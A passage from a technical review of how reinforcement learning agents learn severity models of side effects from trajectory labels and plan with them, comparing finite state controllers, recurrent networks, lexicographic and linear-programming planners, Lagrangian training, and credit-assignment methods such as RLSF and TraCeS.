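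The seven-node controller must be using an approximation, which could work in at least two ways. If most training routes are about 28 steps long, "more than 25%" is nearly the same as "at least eight splashes". Random moves between nodes can also let a few nodes count more splashes. If the controller leaves a node with probability one third at each splash, that node stands for about three splashes, though the controller will sometimes leave it too early or too late.

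Both approximations depend on the routes staying similar to those in the training data. A controller that had learned "eight splashes" would wrongly label a 40-step route with eight splashes as mild, although only 20% of its steps are splashes. It would also miss a 20-step route with six splashes, which is 30%. When the agent plans with the controller, its new policy may well take longer or shorter routes than those in the training data.

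The rug rule is difficult in a different way, because pushing the box over the same cell twice doesn't dirty any more of the rug. If the features only record that the robot is pushing on a rug, the controller counts the second pass as new dirt. It would also apply the wrong limit to a rug of another size, because 25% of that rug is a different number of cells.

Adding counters is one way around the limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) extends reward machines with counters that the machine can raise or lower at each step. A running score is enough for the 25% rule. It goes up by 3 for each splash and down by 1 for each step without a splash, and the trajectory is mild if the score ends above zero. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a machine with two or more counters is as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer.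 However, a planner then has to track the score as well as the node, and the score can take many more values than a seven-node controller has nodes.

### A recurrent network on raw trajectories

Low and colleagues do without hand-made features. Their severity model is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step it receives the state and action as plain numbers, such as the agent's coordinates and movement, and updates a list of numbers $h_t$, its summary of the trajectory so far. Each entry in the list changes by the same formula:

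$$\text{new entry} = g\times\text{old entry} + (1-g)\times\text{proposed entry}.$$

The network computes the proposed entry from the current step and the old summary. It also computes the gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1 for each entry. An entry keeps its old value when its gate is near 1 and takes the proposed value when its gate is near 0. Gates near 1 therefore let the network carry a fact from the start of a trajectory to the end. After the last step, the network converts the summary into a probability for each severity category.

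Training adjusts the weights in these calculations so that the network gives the correct categories higher probability. The network has two layers of 64 units, and training switches off a random half of the units at a time, a common way to reduce overfitting. Low and colleagues trained a policy that ignored side effects, saved the agent's trajectories along the way and labelled them with the hidden rule. The data therefore include clumsy behaviour from early in training as well as efficient behaviour from the trained agent.

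They tested it on the heating task and on a navigation task, where the agent crosses a plane with a dirty zone between it and the goal. Spending fewer than two timesteps in the zone is harmless, two or three is mild, and four or more is severe. The network has to learn where the zone is, that time spent in it matters, and what the severity thresholds are, using only coordinates and one label per trajectory.

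A controller could represent both of these rules exactly if given the right feature. With a feature for "in the dirty zone", navigation takes five nodes besides the start and terminal nodes, one for each count from zero to "four or more". Heating takes seven, because the controller has to remember both the current run of hot timesteps and whether an earlier run was already mild. These rules are simpler to remember than the 25% rule in the driving task. The network's tasks are harder mainly because it has to discover the features.

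A GRU is also limited in how far it can count. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that the entries of $h_t$ always stay between −1 and 1. On a computer with limited numerical precision, a GRU therefore has a finite number of possible summaries, just as a controller has a finite number of nodes, although the GRU has vastly more. They say that in practice it can learn to count up to some limit seen in training but won't generalise well beyond it.

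They tested this by training networks to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The GRU made mistakes even within that range, accepting strings with one b too many once there were more than 38 a's. It classified 87% of 1,000 test strings correctly. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a related design whose memory entries can grow without bound, classified them all correctly. An LSTM might be the better choice for severity rules that depend on a share of the route, though Low and colleagues chose the GRU as a compromise between accuracy and size.

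### How much data each model used

The published training sets differ enormously in size:

| Task | Model | Input | Severity depends on | Training trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box pushing | Controller, 8 nodes | Hand-made features | Share of rug dirtied | 75 |
| Driving | Controller, 7 nodes | Hand-made features | Share of route, pedestrians | 300 |
| Navigation | GRU | Raw numbers | Total timesteps in zone | Nearly 200,000 |
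| Heating | GRU | Raw numbers | Longest run of hot timesteps | Nearly 200,000 |

We can't conclude from these numbers that a controller needs a thousandth of the data the network does, because the two models have never been given the same task with the same input. The controller is given its features, in a grid with a limited number of cells, while the network has to find boundaries in a continuous space. Without a person to supply a feature like "in a puddle with pedestrians nearby", learning it might take many thousands of labels. Low and colleagues also had a program to do the labelling, so they had little reason to use fewer labels, and they report results for one size of training set rather than the smallest that would have worked.

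The controller figures also understate how many labels went into the finished controllers, because they leave out the test trajectories Srivastava used to choose among the ten random starts. There were 305 test trajectories for box pushing and 1,155 for driving, which brings the totals to 380 and 1,455 labels.

Low and colleagues also applied a simpler network, which had no memory and judged one state and action at a time, to grid versions of box pushing and driving, where harm depends on single actions. About 1,700 labels were enough for box pushing and about 3,500 for driving. This isn't a direct comparison either, because a label on a single action gives more precise information than a label on a whole trajectory, but the results suggest that neural networks don't inherently require 200,000 labels.

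Better evidence comes from outside the side-effects literature. In *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020) trained finite automata, which change state by fixed rules, and LSTMs on the same sequences of symbols. The automata classified 57% of 283 household sensor recordings correctly and the LSTM 56%. Both reached 99% on 2,520 sequences from a virtual home. The LSTM did better on longer sequences, scoring 87% against 78% on 893 sequences from a mystery game and 70% against 60% on 283 malware records that averaged over 200 steps. So a recurrent network can match or beat an automaton with a few hundred examples when both get the same ready-made symbols. Most of the gap in the table above probably comes from the features and the tasks, not the type of model.

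Shvo and colleagues also show that an automaton can easily overfit. They compared their method, which limits the number of nodes and penalises moves between them, with one that only maximises accuracy on the training data. On the household recordings, their method scored 57% and the simpler one 36%. Srivastava and colleagues control overfitting only by limiting the number of nodes, and Srivastava reports that an automaton with nine nodes already overfitted the driving data.

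### Which model a person can read

Srivastava and colleagues argue that a controller is easier to explain than a black-box model. It is smaller, and a person can draw seven or eight nodes on a page. But learned nodes have no names, so someone has to work out from the transitions what each one means, such as "about three splashes so far". Probabilities between 0 and 1 make this harder, because the same trajectory can then lead to several nodes. The thesis doesn't show a learned controller, so readers can't judge how clear one is.

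Shvo and colleagues describe three uses for an automaton whose moves are fixed. A program can find the smallest change to a trajectory that would alter its label, which in the driving task might give "this route would have been harmless if the car had slowed down at the third puddle". It can also check whether a statement holds for every possible trajectory, for example that a splash beside a pedestrian always leads to "severe". A person can add a missing rule without retraining, by combining the automaton with a second one that enforces the rule. They left open whether users find any of this helpful. Using these tools on a severity controller would require replacing its probabilities with fixed moves, for instance by keeping only the most probable move from each node, and then checking that its predictions were still good.

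A GRU summarizes a trajectory as a list of numbers with no individual meanings. When Weiss and colleagues plotted these numbers for their trained networks, they could identify the ones that did the counting in the LSTM, but they found the GRU much harder to interpret. One practical advantage of a GRU is that its output changes smoothly with its input, so a program can calculate how much each step of a trajectory affected the predicted severity. Low and colleagues use this to decide which actions the policy should change.

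## Planning with a learned severity model

A severity model predicts which behaviour is harmful, but the agent still has to find a policy that avoids the harm without giving up too much of its task. The planner depends on the kind of model. A lexicographic planner works with penalties on single actions, and a linear program can find a policy when the model is a finite state controller. When the model is a neural network that takes continuous states as input, the agent improves its policy through many small adjustments.

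### How much slack a clean route needs

The slack $\zeta$ is in the units of the task, such as steps or minutes. With too little slack the agent has no room for a cleaner route, and with too much it may neglect the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm for the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid harm completely:

1. Find the best policy for the task with every action available. Its value is $V^*$.
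2. Remove every action that does any harm in the state where the agent would take it, and find the best policy again. Its value is $V_{\text{clean}}$.
3. If no policy can complete the task any more, return infinity. Otherwise return $\zeta=|V^*-V_{\text{clean}}|$.

If the quickest route takes 14 steps and the quickest clean route takes 20, the slack needed is 6, ignoring discounting. A smaller slack can't be enough, because every harmless policy uses only the actions left after step 2, and no policy limited to those actions has a value above $V_{\text{clean}}$.

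This proof assumes that the algorithm knows which actions do harm. A learned model can mistake a harmless action for a harmful one, and removing that action can make the slack too large. Missing a harmful action can make the slack too small. The algorithm also works only if harm depends on single actions. Under the history-dependent driving rule, splashing an empty pavement is harmless for up to a quarter of the route, so the algorithm can't single out a particular splash to remove in advance.

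When the algorithm returns an infinite slack, or one larger than the user will accept, the user has to choose the slack. For rooms without a clean route, Saisubramanian and colleagues used 15% of the task's cost, because the slack calculated for other layouts was typically no more than that. They also tried giving the agent only part of the calculated slack, from 40% upwards. Harm tended to fall as the agent got more of the slack, and the average cost of the task hardly changed.

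The smallest slack that removes all harm may still give up too much of the task's value. In one example, a slack of 25% of that value leaves an expected penalty of 3, and removing the penalty takes a slack of 50%. A single mildly harmful action has a penalty of 5 on the same scale. Many users would therefore prefer a quicker robot that occasionally leaves a stain, but the algorithm still returns 50%.

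### The lexicographic planner

A lexicographic planner ranks its objectives in strict order and compares plans on the second objective only when they tie on the first. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) added slack, which lets the planner accept a small loss on the first objective to gain on the second. Its example is a car that can drive itself on some roads, where the driver wants a short journey first and little manual driving second. Saisubramanian and colleagues make completing the task the first objective and reducing harm the second.

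The planner starts by solving the task alone. This gives $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well for the task afterwards. In each state it then keeps only the actions that are nearly as good as the best one:

$$A_2(s)=\Big\{a:\ \max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\le\eta\Big\},\qquad \eta=(1-\gamma)\,\zeta.$$

Finally, it plans again using only these actions, this time minimising the total predicted penalty. If several policies tie for the lowest penalty, it chooses the one that does the task best.

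The allowance $\eta$ is much smaller than the slack because the planner applies it at every step. In the worst case the agent loses $\eta$ each time it acts. Discounting makes later losses count for less, so the total loss is at most

$$\eta+\gamma\eta+\gamma^2\eta+\dots=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}=\zeta.$$

Wray and colleagues prove that, from any state, this keeps the total within the slack. They describe it as a worst-case guarantee that can be relaxed in practice.

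The guarantee is expensive when avoiding harm takes one large payment. Srivastava and colleagues show this with two tiny box-pushing rooms, one of four cells and one of eight, where the robot can protect the rug by wrapping the box. Wrapping costs 5 and the slack is also 5, so the robot can afford it. But with $\gamma=0.99$ the allowance for each state is

$$\eta=(1-0.99)\times 5=0.05.$$

Wrapping the box is about 5 worse for the task than the best action. This gap is a hundred times the allowance, so the planner removes wrapping before it considers harm. The robot therefore dirties the rug even with a perfect model of the side effects. It could wrap the box only if the user raised the slack to nearly 500, even though the room takes only a few steps to cross.

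Most of the slack also goes unused on short tasks. The geometric series assumes that the agent uses slack at every step forever, but a run of $H$ steps can use at most a fraction $1-\gamma^H$ of it. This fraction is about a quarter for 28 steps, the length of a direct route across the 15 by 15 grid.

The same arithmetic explains why the planner failed in Srivastava and colleagues' driving task. A slow move costs 1 more than a fast one, so the planner allows it only if $\eta$ is at least 1, which requires a slack of 100. Crossing the grid at full speed costs about 28. The largest slack in the experiment was 25% of that, or about 7, so the planner could never slow the car down, however good its predictions were.

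The same planner worked well for Saisubramanian and colleagues, which is puzzling because their car also incurred an extra penalty of 1 for slowing down. They used $\gamma=0.95$, which makes the allowance a twentieth of the slack instead of a hundredth, but a slow move would still need a slack of 20. Their implementation may have used a looser allowance, as Wray and colleagues suggest, or their layouts may have had detours that avoided side effects with almost no added penalty. The poor results that Srivastava and colleagues report are therefore evidence against the strict allowance more than against putting the task first.

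A planner can keep the ordering but drop the allowance. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) point out in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* that restricting actions state by state can give a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead solve a series of constrained problems. For side effects, the planner would first find $V^*$, then minimise total harm among all policies whose total loss is at most $\zeta$. The robot could then use its whole slack to wrap the box. The second problem always has a solution, because the policy that ignores harm stays within any slack.

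Later work on side effects has nevertheless kept the per-state allowance. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies warehouse robots that are harmless alone but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor divides the joint penalty among the robots, and each robot replans with the lexicographic method.

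The order of the objectives can also change during a journey. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) gives the example of a car that puts travel time first on a motorway, pedestrian safety first in a busy city, and avoiding uneven surfaces first near roadworks. The planner computes a policy for each ordering and combines them. The combined policy can send the car round in circles, for example if the city policy directs it into the roadworks and the roadworks policy directs it back, so the planner checks that the car can reach its goal from every state. If it can't, the planner recomputes the policies, starting with those for the less important contexts.

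### Joining the environment to the controller

A lexicographic planner adds up penalties on single actions, so it can't represent a rule such as "mild above 25% of the route". Srivastava and colleagues solve this with controller-assisted safe planning, which treats the controller's current node as part of the agent's situation. A joint state $(u,s)$ consists of a controller node $u$ and an environment state $s$. When the agent acts, both parts move, the controller on reading the step's observation $\sigma$:

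$$P(u',s'\mid u,s,a)=T(s,a,s')\,\delta(u'\mid u,\sigma).$$

The next joint state depends only on the current one and the action, so standard planning methods apply again. The car can behave differently at the same puddle depending on how many splashes the controller has counted. An eight-node controller makes the box task only eight times larger. Recording every dirty rug cell would enlarge it far more.

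The planner chooses visit counts first and works out the policy from them. The variable $y(u,s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in joint state $(u,s)$, with later visits discounted. Both the reward and the predicted harm are sums of these counts multiplied by fixed numbers, so the whole problem is a linear program:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{y}\quad & \sum_{u,s,a} r(s,a)\,y(u,s,a)\\[2pt]
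\text{flow:}\quad & \sum_a y(u',s',a)=b_0(u',s')+\gamma\sum_{u,s,a}P(u',s'\mid u,s,a)\,y(u,s,a)\quad\text{for all }u',s'\\
\text{sign:}\quad & y(u,s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for all }u,s,a\\
\text{harm:}\quad & y(c)=\sum_{u,s,a}y(u,s,a)\sum_{s'}P(u_\perp,s'\mid u,s,a)\,\omega(c\mid u,\sigma)\\
\text{tolerance:}\quad & y(c)\le\alpha_c\quad\text{for every harmful category }c\\
\text{slack:}\quad & V^*-\sum_{u,s,a}r(s,a)\,y(u,s,a)\le\zeta
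\end{aligned}
$$

The flow constraint keeps the counts consistent with how the agent can move between joint states. The left side is how often the agent acts in a joint state, and the right side is how often it arrives there, by starting there (with probability $b_0$) or by moving in from elsewhere. If the agent starts in one joint state, never returns to it, and moves to a second with probability 0.9, the second has a count of $0.99\times0.9=0.891$ after one step. Without this constraint, the program could include rewards from joint states that the agent never reaches. The sign constraint prevents negative counts.

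The harm constraint computes how often the controller will output category $c$. For each joint state and action, it multiplies the visit count by the probability that the controller moves to its terminal node $u_\perp$ and outputs $c$. Each trajectory enters the terminal node once, so the program counts each label once. The tolerance constraint caps the result. The slack constraint limits total task loss over the whole run, with no per-step allowance.

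Once a solver has found the best counts $y^*$, the policy follows by division:

$$\pi(a\mid u,s)=\frac{y^*(u,s,a)}{\sum_{a'}y^*(u,s,a')}.$$

In the four-cell room, the tolerance is 0, so the program can't include any visit that leads the controller to output a harmful label. This rules out pushing the bare box over the rug. Wrapping the box adds 5 to the cost, which is exactly the slack allowed. The robot wraps the box once, early, and causes no harm in either of the tiny rooms.

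The slack constraint can leave the program without a solution, but it never changes which policy the program selects. The program maximizes task value among the policies that meet the tolerances, so if the best of these loses more than $\zeta$, every other policy that meets them does too. Raising the slack may therefore yield a plan where there was none before, but it won't reduce a plan's side effects. If the slack is too low, the user gets no plan, even if a slightly harmful policy would have been acceptable. By contrast, the series of constrained problems that Miura and colleagues describe would return the least harmful policy within the slack.

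Discounting somewhat loosens any tolerance above 0. When $\gamma=0.99$, a label at the end of a 28-step route counts as about 0.76 of an occurrence, so a tolerance of 0.1 permits harm in about 13% of runs.

The best policy may also need to choose actions at random. Miura and colleagues give an example with two paths to the goal. One has a task cost of 0 and a secondary cost of 1, which here could stand for harm. The other has a task cost of 1 and does no harm. With a slack of 0.3, the agent should take the harmless path 30% of the time, which reduces the expected harm to 0.7. If it had to choose the same path every time, only the harmful one would fit within the slack. Finding the best policy without randomness is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

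A tolerance above zero therefore allows planned harm as well as accidental harm. If severe harm saves time and the user tolerates it in 5% of runs, the linear program may produce a policy that takes a severely harmful route in about 5% of runs to save time. The user may have meant the tolerance to cover only accidents.

Linear programming also becomes impractical when there are too many states. The driving task has 225 cells, two speeds, seven controller nodes and eight actions, which gives about 25,000 visit counts. That is manageable, but the number grows with every feature added to the state, and the basic program includes even states that a sensible plan would never visit. Miura and colleagues use a heuristic search that adds states only when a promising plan reaches them.

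### What controller-assisted planning achieved

In their main experiments, Srivastava and colleagues set the tolerances to 0. The first two rows below give the share of runs with any harm, and the last two give the share with severe harm under the history-dependent rules. The lexicographic planner learned its penalties from approval labels, and its figures cover slacks of 15 to 25%.

| Task | Ignoring harm | Lexicographic planner | Controller, 15% slack | Controller, 20% slack |
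| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box, single actions | 97% | 97% | No plan | 0 |
| Driving, single actions | 100% | 100% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Box, history-dependent | 95% | 94–95% | No plan | 0 |
| Driving, history-dependent | 100% | 94–99% | 0 | 0 |

The controller-assisted policies caused no mild harm in the history-dependent tasks either, and a slack of 25% gave the same results as 20%. Giving the lexicographic planner the true penalties made almost no difference, except in one published entry for the box task. With the true penalties and 15% slack, that entry shows 95% mild and 2% severe harm, the reverse of the results at 20% and 25%. More slack shouldn't make harm worse, so the two figures were probably swapped.

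These large improvements came from controllers that mislabelled about one test trajectory in ten. The errors mattered little, perhaps because a policy with zero tolerance stays well away from borderline cases. A controller can mislabel a borderline route with eight splashes and still correctly label a route with no splashes as harmless.

The box task is a weak test of whether tracking history helps. Dirtying even one cell of the rug counts as mild harm, and the tolerance for mild harm was 0, so the robot had to keep the whole rug clean, just as in the version with single-action harm. It isn't surprising that both versions had no plan at 15% slack and no harm at 20%. In both, the lowest-cost policy that the controller considered harmless must have cost between 15% and 20% more than the original. The driving task is a better test, because the car may splash an empty pavement on up to a quarter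 of its route, and a planner that counts splashes can use this to save time. But the results don't show whether the policy did so or slowed down at every puddle.

Tolerances above zero test the counting more directly. In her thesis, Srivastava tried three combinations of tolerances between 0.1 and 0.3, with a slack of 15%. Controllers with eight nodes worked best for box pushing, and controllers with seven worked best for driving. With only five nodes, the planner found no driving plan for two of the three combinations.

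Srivastava and colleagues report that the eight-node controller avoided all harm in these box-pushing tests. Yet it found no plan at the same slack with a tolerance of 0, which is hard to explain because a harmless policy would satisfy that tolerance too. The controller may have assigned a small probability of harm to some harmless routes, which a tolerance of 0.1 would allow but a tolerance of 0 would rule out. If so, requiring zero predicted harm made the robot reject good plans because of errors in the severity model.

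The agent also has to run the controller as it acts, because its policy depends on the current node. Srivastava and colleagues assume the agent can observe this node. But a learned controller can move between nodes at random, so two identical drives may end in different nodes, one standing for "few splashes" and the other for "many". The car might then splash more after the first drive than after the second, although the pavement is equally wet. The linear program calculates harm as if the node contained everything relevant about the past, which is another reason to check the finished policy in simulation.

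### The Lagrangian method for continuous problems

Temperatures and positions are continuous in the heating and navigation tasks of Low and colleagues, so no finite table of visit counts can cover the infinitely many states. The severity model is a recurrent network and has no nodes to join to the states. The policy is also a neural network, and training changes its parameters $\theta$ a little at a time.

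The Lagrangian method turns each limit on harm into a penalty whose size changes during training. Let $\hat C_c(\tau)$ be the severity model's predicted probability that trajectory $\tau$ belongs to category $c$. The method works with the expression

$$L(\lambda,\theta)=J_R(\theta)-\sum_c\lambda_c\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat C_c(\tau)\big]-\alpha_c\Big),$$

where $J_R(\theta)$ is the expected task reward and the multiplier $\lambda_c$ is the current price of harm in category $c$. Training alternates between two updates. One changes $\theta$ to increase $L$, which means more reward and less predicted harm. The other raises $\lambda_c$ if predicted harm is above the tolerance and lowers it if harm is below, but never takes it below zero. The price settles when the policy is just within its limit, or falls to zero if the limit makes no difference.

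The method learns a multiplier that sets how heavily to penalize harm, so nobody has to choose it in advance, but learning it can be slow. In the navigation task, the multiplier started at 1 and had a learning rate of 0.003. If every trajectory is harmful and the tolerance is 5%, a plain gradient step adds $0.003\times0.95$, so doubling the multiplier from 1 to 2 takes about 350 updates. The method also finds only a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve, whereas a linear program finds the best policy for its model.

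To update $\theta$, the method needs the gradient of predicted harm, which measures how the prediction would change if each parameter changed slightly. Low and colleagues compare two ways to estimate this gradient.

#### Scoring whole trajectories

The score-function estimator runs the policy and uses only the severity model's final output for each trajectory:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat C_c(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat C_c(\tau)-\alpha_c\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

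With a tolerance of 0.05, a trajectory with a predicted harm of 0.98 gets a weight of 0.93, so the update makes every action in it less likely. A trajectory with a predicted harm of 0.01 gets a weight of −0.04, so the update makes every action in it slightly more likely. Subtracting the tolerance doesn't change the average gradient, but it makes the estimate less noisy.

This estimator doesn't need a model of the environment, but Low and colleagues identify three weaknesses. Its estimates vary a lot between batches of trajectories, errors in the severity model add to that variation, and it penalizes every step in a trajectory equally. If a robot takes 28 steps and pushes the box over the rug in three of them, the update also discourages the 25 harmless steps, including picking up the box.

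#### Differentiating through the severity model

The pathwise estimator follows the effect of each action through to the predicted label. For this, it has to write the trajectory as a smooth function of the policy's parameters. Low and colleagues do so by drawing the random part of each step separately. If the next state follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ (here a number, not the controller's observation), they write

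$$s_{t+1}=\mu(s_t,a_t)+\sigma(s_t,a_t)\,\xi_{t+1},$$

where $\xi_{t+1}$ is a random number that doesn't depend on the policy. They treat the policy's random choice of action in the same way, with a smooth approximation for choices between separate options such as left and right. Once the random numbers are fixed, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\hat C_c(\tau)=\sum_t\left(\frac{\partial\hat C_c}{\partial s_t}\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\hat C_c}{\partial a_t}\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial\theta}\right),$$

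and averaging this over many trajectories gives the gradient of the expected harm.

In the navigation task, for example, steering slightly to one side early shifts all the later positions, which may shorten the time in the dirty zone. The derivative adds up these effects and gives the size and direction of the change that would help. Steps that barely affect the label change little. Finding the steps that caused a bad label from the trajectory's score alone is a separate problem.

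This precision depends on the agent having a differentiable model of how its actions change the environment. That is a reasonable requirement for a thermostat with a physical model of a building, but such a model is harder to provide for a robot in a cluttered home.

The severity model can also be too confident for its gradient to be useful. When a network turns an internal score $z$ into a probability $p$, the probability changes with the score at the rate

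$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z}=p\,(1-p).$$

At $p=0.5$ the rate is 0.25, but at $p=0.9999$ it is about 0.0001, 2,500 times smaller. A policy that is almost certain to do harm may therefore get almost no guidance on how to stop, and the multiplier on harm would have to rise enormously to compensate. A severity model that fits its training labels more accurately can thus be worse for planning if its predictions are too close to 0 or 1. Low and colleagues use dropout, which randomly switches off units, to reduce overfitting, and they recommend it here because it also helps keep the model's outputs away from 0 and 1. They also start the multiplier above zero, so that the policy doesn't move deep into harmful behaviour before the multiplier has risen.

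#### Results on grids and in continuous tasks

Low and colleagues first tested both estimators on their single-action versions of box pushing and driving, with the usual penalties of 5 and 10. For comparison, they ran the lexicographic planner with strict approval labels.

| Method | Box penalty | Box reward | Driving penalty | Driving reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexicographic planner | 0.76 | −30.43 | 8.24 | −26.59 |
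| Lagrangian, score-function estimator | 59.00 | −28.29 | 5.10 | −28.10 |
| Lagrangian, pathwise estimator | 0.30 | −26.80 | 2.97 | −25.78 |

The pathwise estimator did best on every measure. In box pushing, the score-function estimator left a penalty per run equal to that of almost six severely harmful actions. Low and colleagues attribute this to the estimator penalizing whole trajectories, although the robot can only do harm while pushing the box.

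The advantage over the lexicographic planner is less certain. In box pushing, the difference of 0.46 equals one mildly harmful action in about eleven runs. In driving, the difference is larger, but the penalties varied widely, with standard deviations of 6.61 for the pathwise estimator and 8.75 for the lexicographic planner. The pathwise policy also averaged more than half a mild splash per drive, even though every layout had a harmless solution and the limit on harm was 0.

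Low and colleagues trained five policies with each method on the continuous tasks, where the target was 95% harmless trajectories, and checked the results against the hidden rule. In navigation, an agent trained only for reward did harm in almost every run. The pathwise estimator nearly always met the target, while the score-function estimator never met it and also earned less reward. In heating, most of the pathwise runs reached a safe policy, but none of the score-function runs settled on an acceptable one.

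In one navigation run, the agent had learned to head for its goal by about epoch 150, and its shortest route crossed the dirty zone. As predicted harm rose, so did the multiplier that penalizes it, and by about epoch 500 the agent had found a way around the zone.

The 95% target capped mild and severe harm together, so a policy that caused severe harm in the remaining 5% of runs would have passed. A user who cares about the difference would need to set a separate tolerance for each severity category, which the method allows.

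### Every limit applies to predicted harm

All three planners work with predicted labels, so none of them directly limits actual harm. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their program solves the original problem only as accurately as the learned controller allows. In their driving task with single-action harm, the program allowed no predicted harm, but the car still splashed someone or something in about 5 of 10,000 runs.

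Planning can make a model's errors matter more than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a robot has 1,000 short routes that all do harm and one long route that doesn't. A severity model whose only error is to mark one short route as harmless is 99.9% accurate. But a planner with enough slack and a tolerance of 0 will choose that route every time, and do harm, because it is the quickest route that the model marks as harmless.

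The same problem affects other kinds of planning with learned models. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) reviews systems that plan treatment using a learned model of how patients respond. It concludes that a safety guarantee holds only to the extent that the model is well calibrated for the situations the planner explores. It also considers it necessary for a clinician to review the system's recommendations and for the system to make none when the model is uncertain. The side-effect planners have no equivalent safeguards, and treat a guess about an unfamiliar route the same way as a confident prediction about a familiar one.

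The gap between predicted and actual harm has a simple upper bound. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\Pr_\pi[\text{harm}]\le\Pr_\pi[\text{predicted harm}]+\Pr_\pi[\text{harm that the model labels "none"}].$$

If the planner limits predicted harm to 5% of runs and the model misses harm in another 3%, the actual rate could be as high as 8%. A user who needs an actual rate of at most 5% would have to set the tolerance at 2%. But the 3% has to be estimated from oracle-labelled trajectories of the new policy, and those don't exist until the planner has finished.

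## Working out which steps caused a bad label

A single "unacceptable" label on a 1,000-step trajectory carries at most one bit of information, but identifying the one step that did the harm takes about ten bits. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. The pathwise estimator handles part of it but needs a differentiable model of the environment. Other methods, which don't need such a model, learn a penalty for each step from labels on longer stretches of behaviour, then pass these penalties to a standard planner.

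The missing information has to come from comparing trajectories. Picking up the box occurs in both accepted and rejected trajectories, so it is probably harmless. Pushing the box over the rug occurs mostly in rejected ones, so it probably caused the bad labels.

### RLSF: giving every step its segment's label

The simplest approach is to copy each label to all the steps it covers, as Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri did in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024). Their method, reinforcement learning from safety feedback (RLSF), assumes that every step is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. It also assumes that the user knows the limit on the total cost. The oracle watches a whole trajectory and then labels it in segments of a fixed length. A segment counts as unsafe if even one of its steps is unsafe, so the probability that it is safe is a product:

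$$p(\text{segment is safe})=\prod_t p(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Fitting this product directly is difficult when segments are long. If an untrained network gives every step a probability of 0.5, the product over 1,000 steps is about $10^{-301}$. When Chirra and colleagues tried fitting it directly, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded, so they gave each step its segment's label and trained an ordinary classifier on single steps. This classifier's loss is never smaller than the original loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the original.

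A perfectly trained classifier would output, for each kind of step, the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments. RLSF assigns the step a cost of 1 if that share is below one half. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its share is 0 and RLSF always assigns it the cost. But RLSF can also assign the cost to harmless steps. Suppose the box-pushing robot dirties the rug in 80% of its training trajectories and the oracle gives each trajectory one label. The robot picks up the box in all of them, so the share for picking up the box is only 20%, and RLSF treats picking up the box as unsafe.

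Because the errors all go in one direction, a policy that stays within the limit on learned costs also stays within it on true costs. The proof assumes correct labels and feedback on every state the agent can meet. However, the agent becomes too cautious, and this is hard to correct because it avoids steps it wrongly considers unsafe and so collects no new labels on them. The opposite mistake is soon corrected because the agent keeps taking the step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compared RLSF with a planner given the true costs on six tasks with a cost limit of 20. RLSF had a lower cost and a lower reward on all six. On a task where a robot has to reach a goal among obstacles, RLSF had a cost of 8.2 and a reward of 5.8, compared with 20.7 and 23.5 for the planner given the true costs.

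Shorter segments reduce these false alarms but require more labels. Chirra and colleagues used one label per trajectory in seven of their tasks but had to label every step in the other seven. Four of those seven involved small obstacles that the robot touched only briefly. One of these four used 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or nearly eight million labels. The other three were driving tasks, where an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labeled unsafe, and the classifier would have had no safe segments for comparison.

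All seven tasks with one label per trajectory also had a cost limit of zero, so any trajectory that contained an unsafe step was over the limit. If the limit were 25 unsafe steps, nearly every trajectory might contain one, and the label would be of little use. The user would also need to know that the limit was 25. Someone who watches a car splash through town can say that the drive was unacceptable without knowing how many unsafe steps it included.

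### Adding memory

RLSF scores each step using only the current state and action, so it can't learn side effects that depend on earlier steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) also multiplies per-step probabilities, but makes each one depend on the trajectory so far. Its severity model is a recurrent network that outputs the logarithm of a probability at every step. The sum of these logarithms is the log-probability that the whole trajectory is safe, so one very negative value is enough to make the model predict "unsafe".

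Low and Kumar tested the method on rules that can't be checked from a single state. A simulated walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a threshold, and a simulated car could spend no more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The policy also received the network's summary of the past, and it did worse on three of the tasks without it. The full method reached its target of 90% safe trajectories, but only after a script had labelled about 400,000 trajectories per task. They collected all this data from an agent that was learning to ignore the constraint, before training the safe policy.

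### Per-step factors in TraCeS

Low and colleagues presented *TraCeS* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It builds on this design but needs neither the costs nor the limit. It updates its severity model, which they call a violation estimator, as the policy changes.

Let $\hat p_t$ be the estimator's predicted probability that no violation has occurred by step $t$, with $\hat p_0=1$ before the agent acts. Each step gets a factor equal to the ratio of two successive predictions, and multiplying the factors gives the prediction for the whole trajectory:

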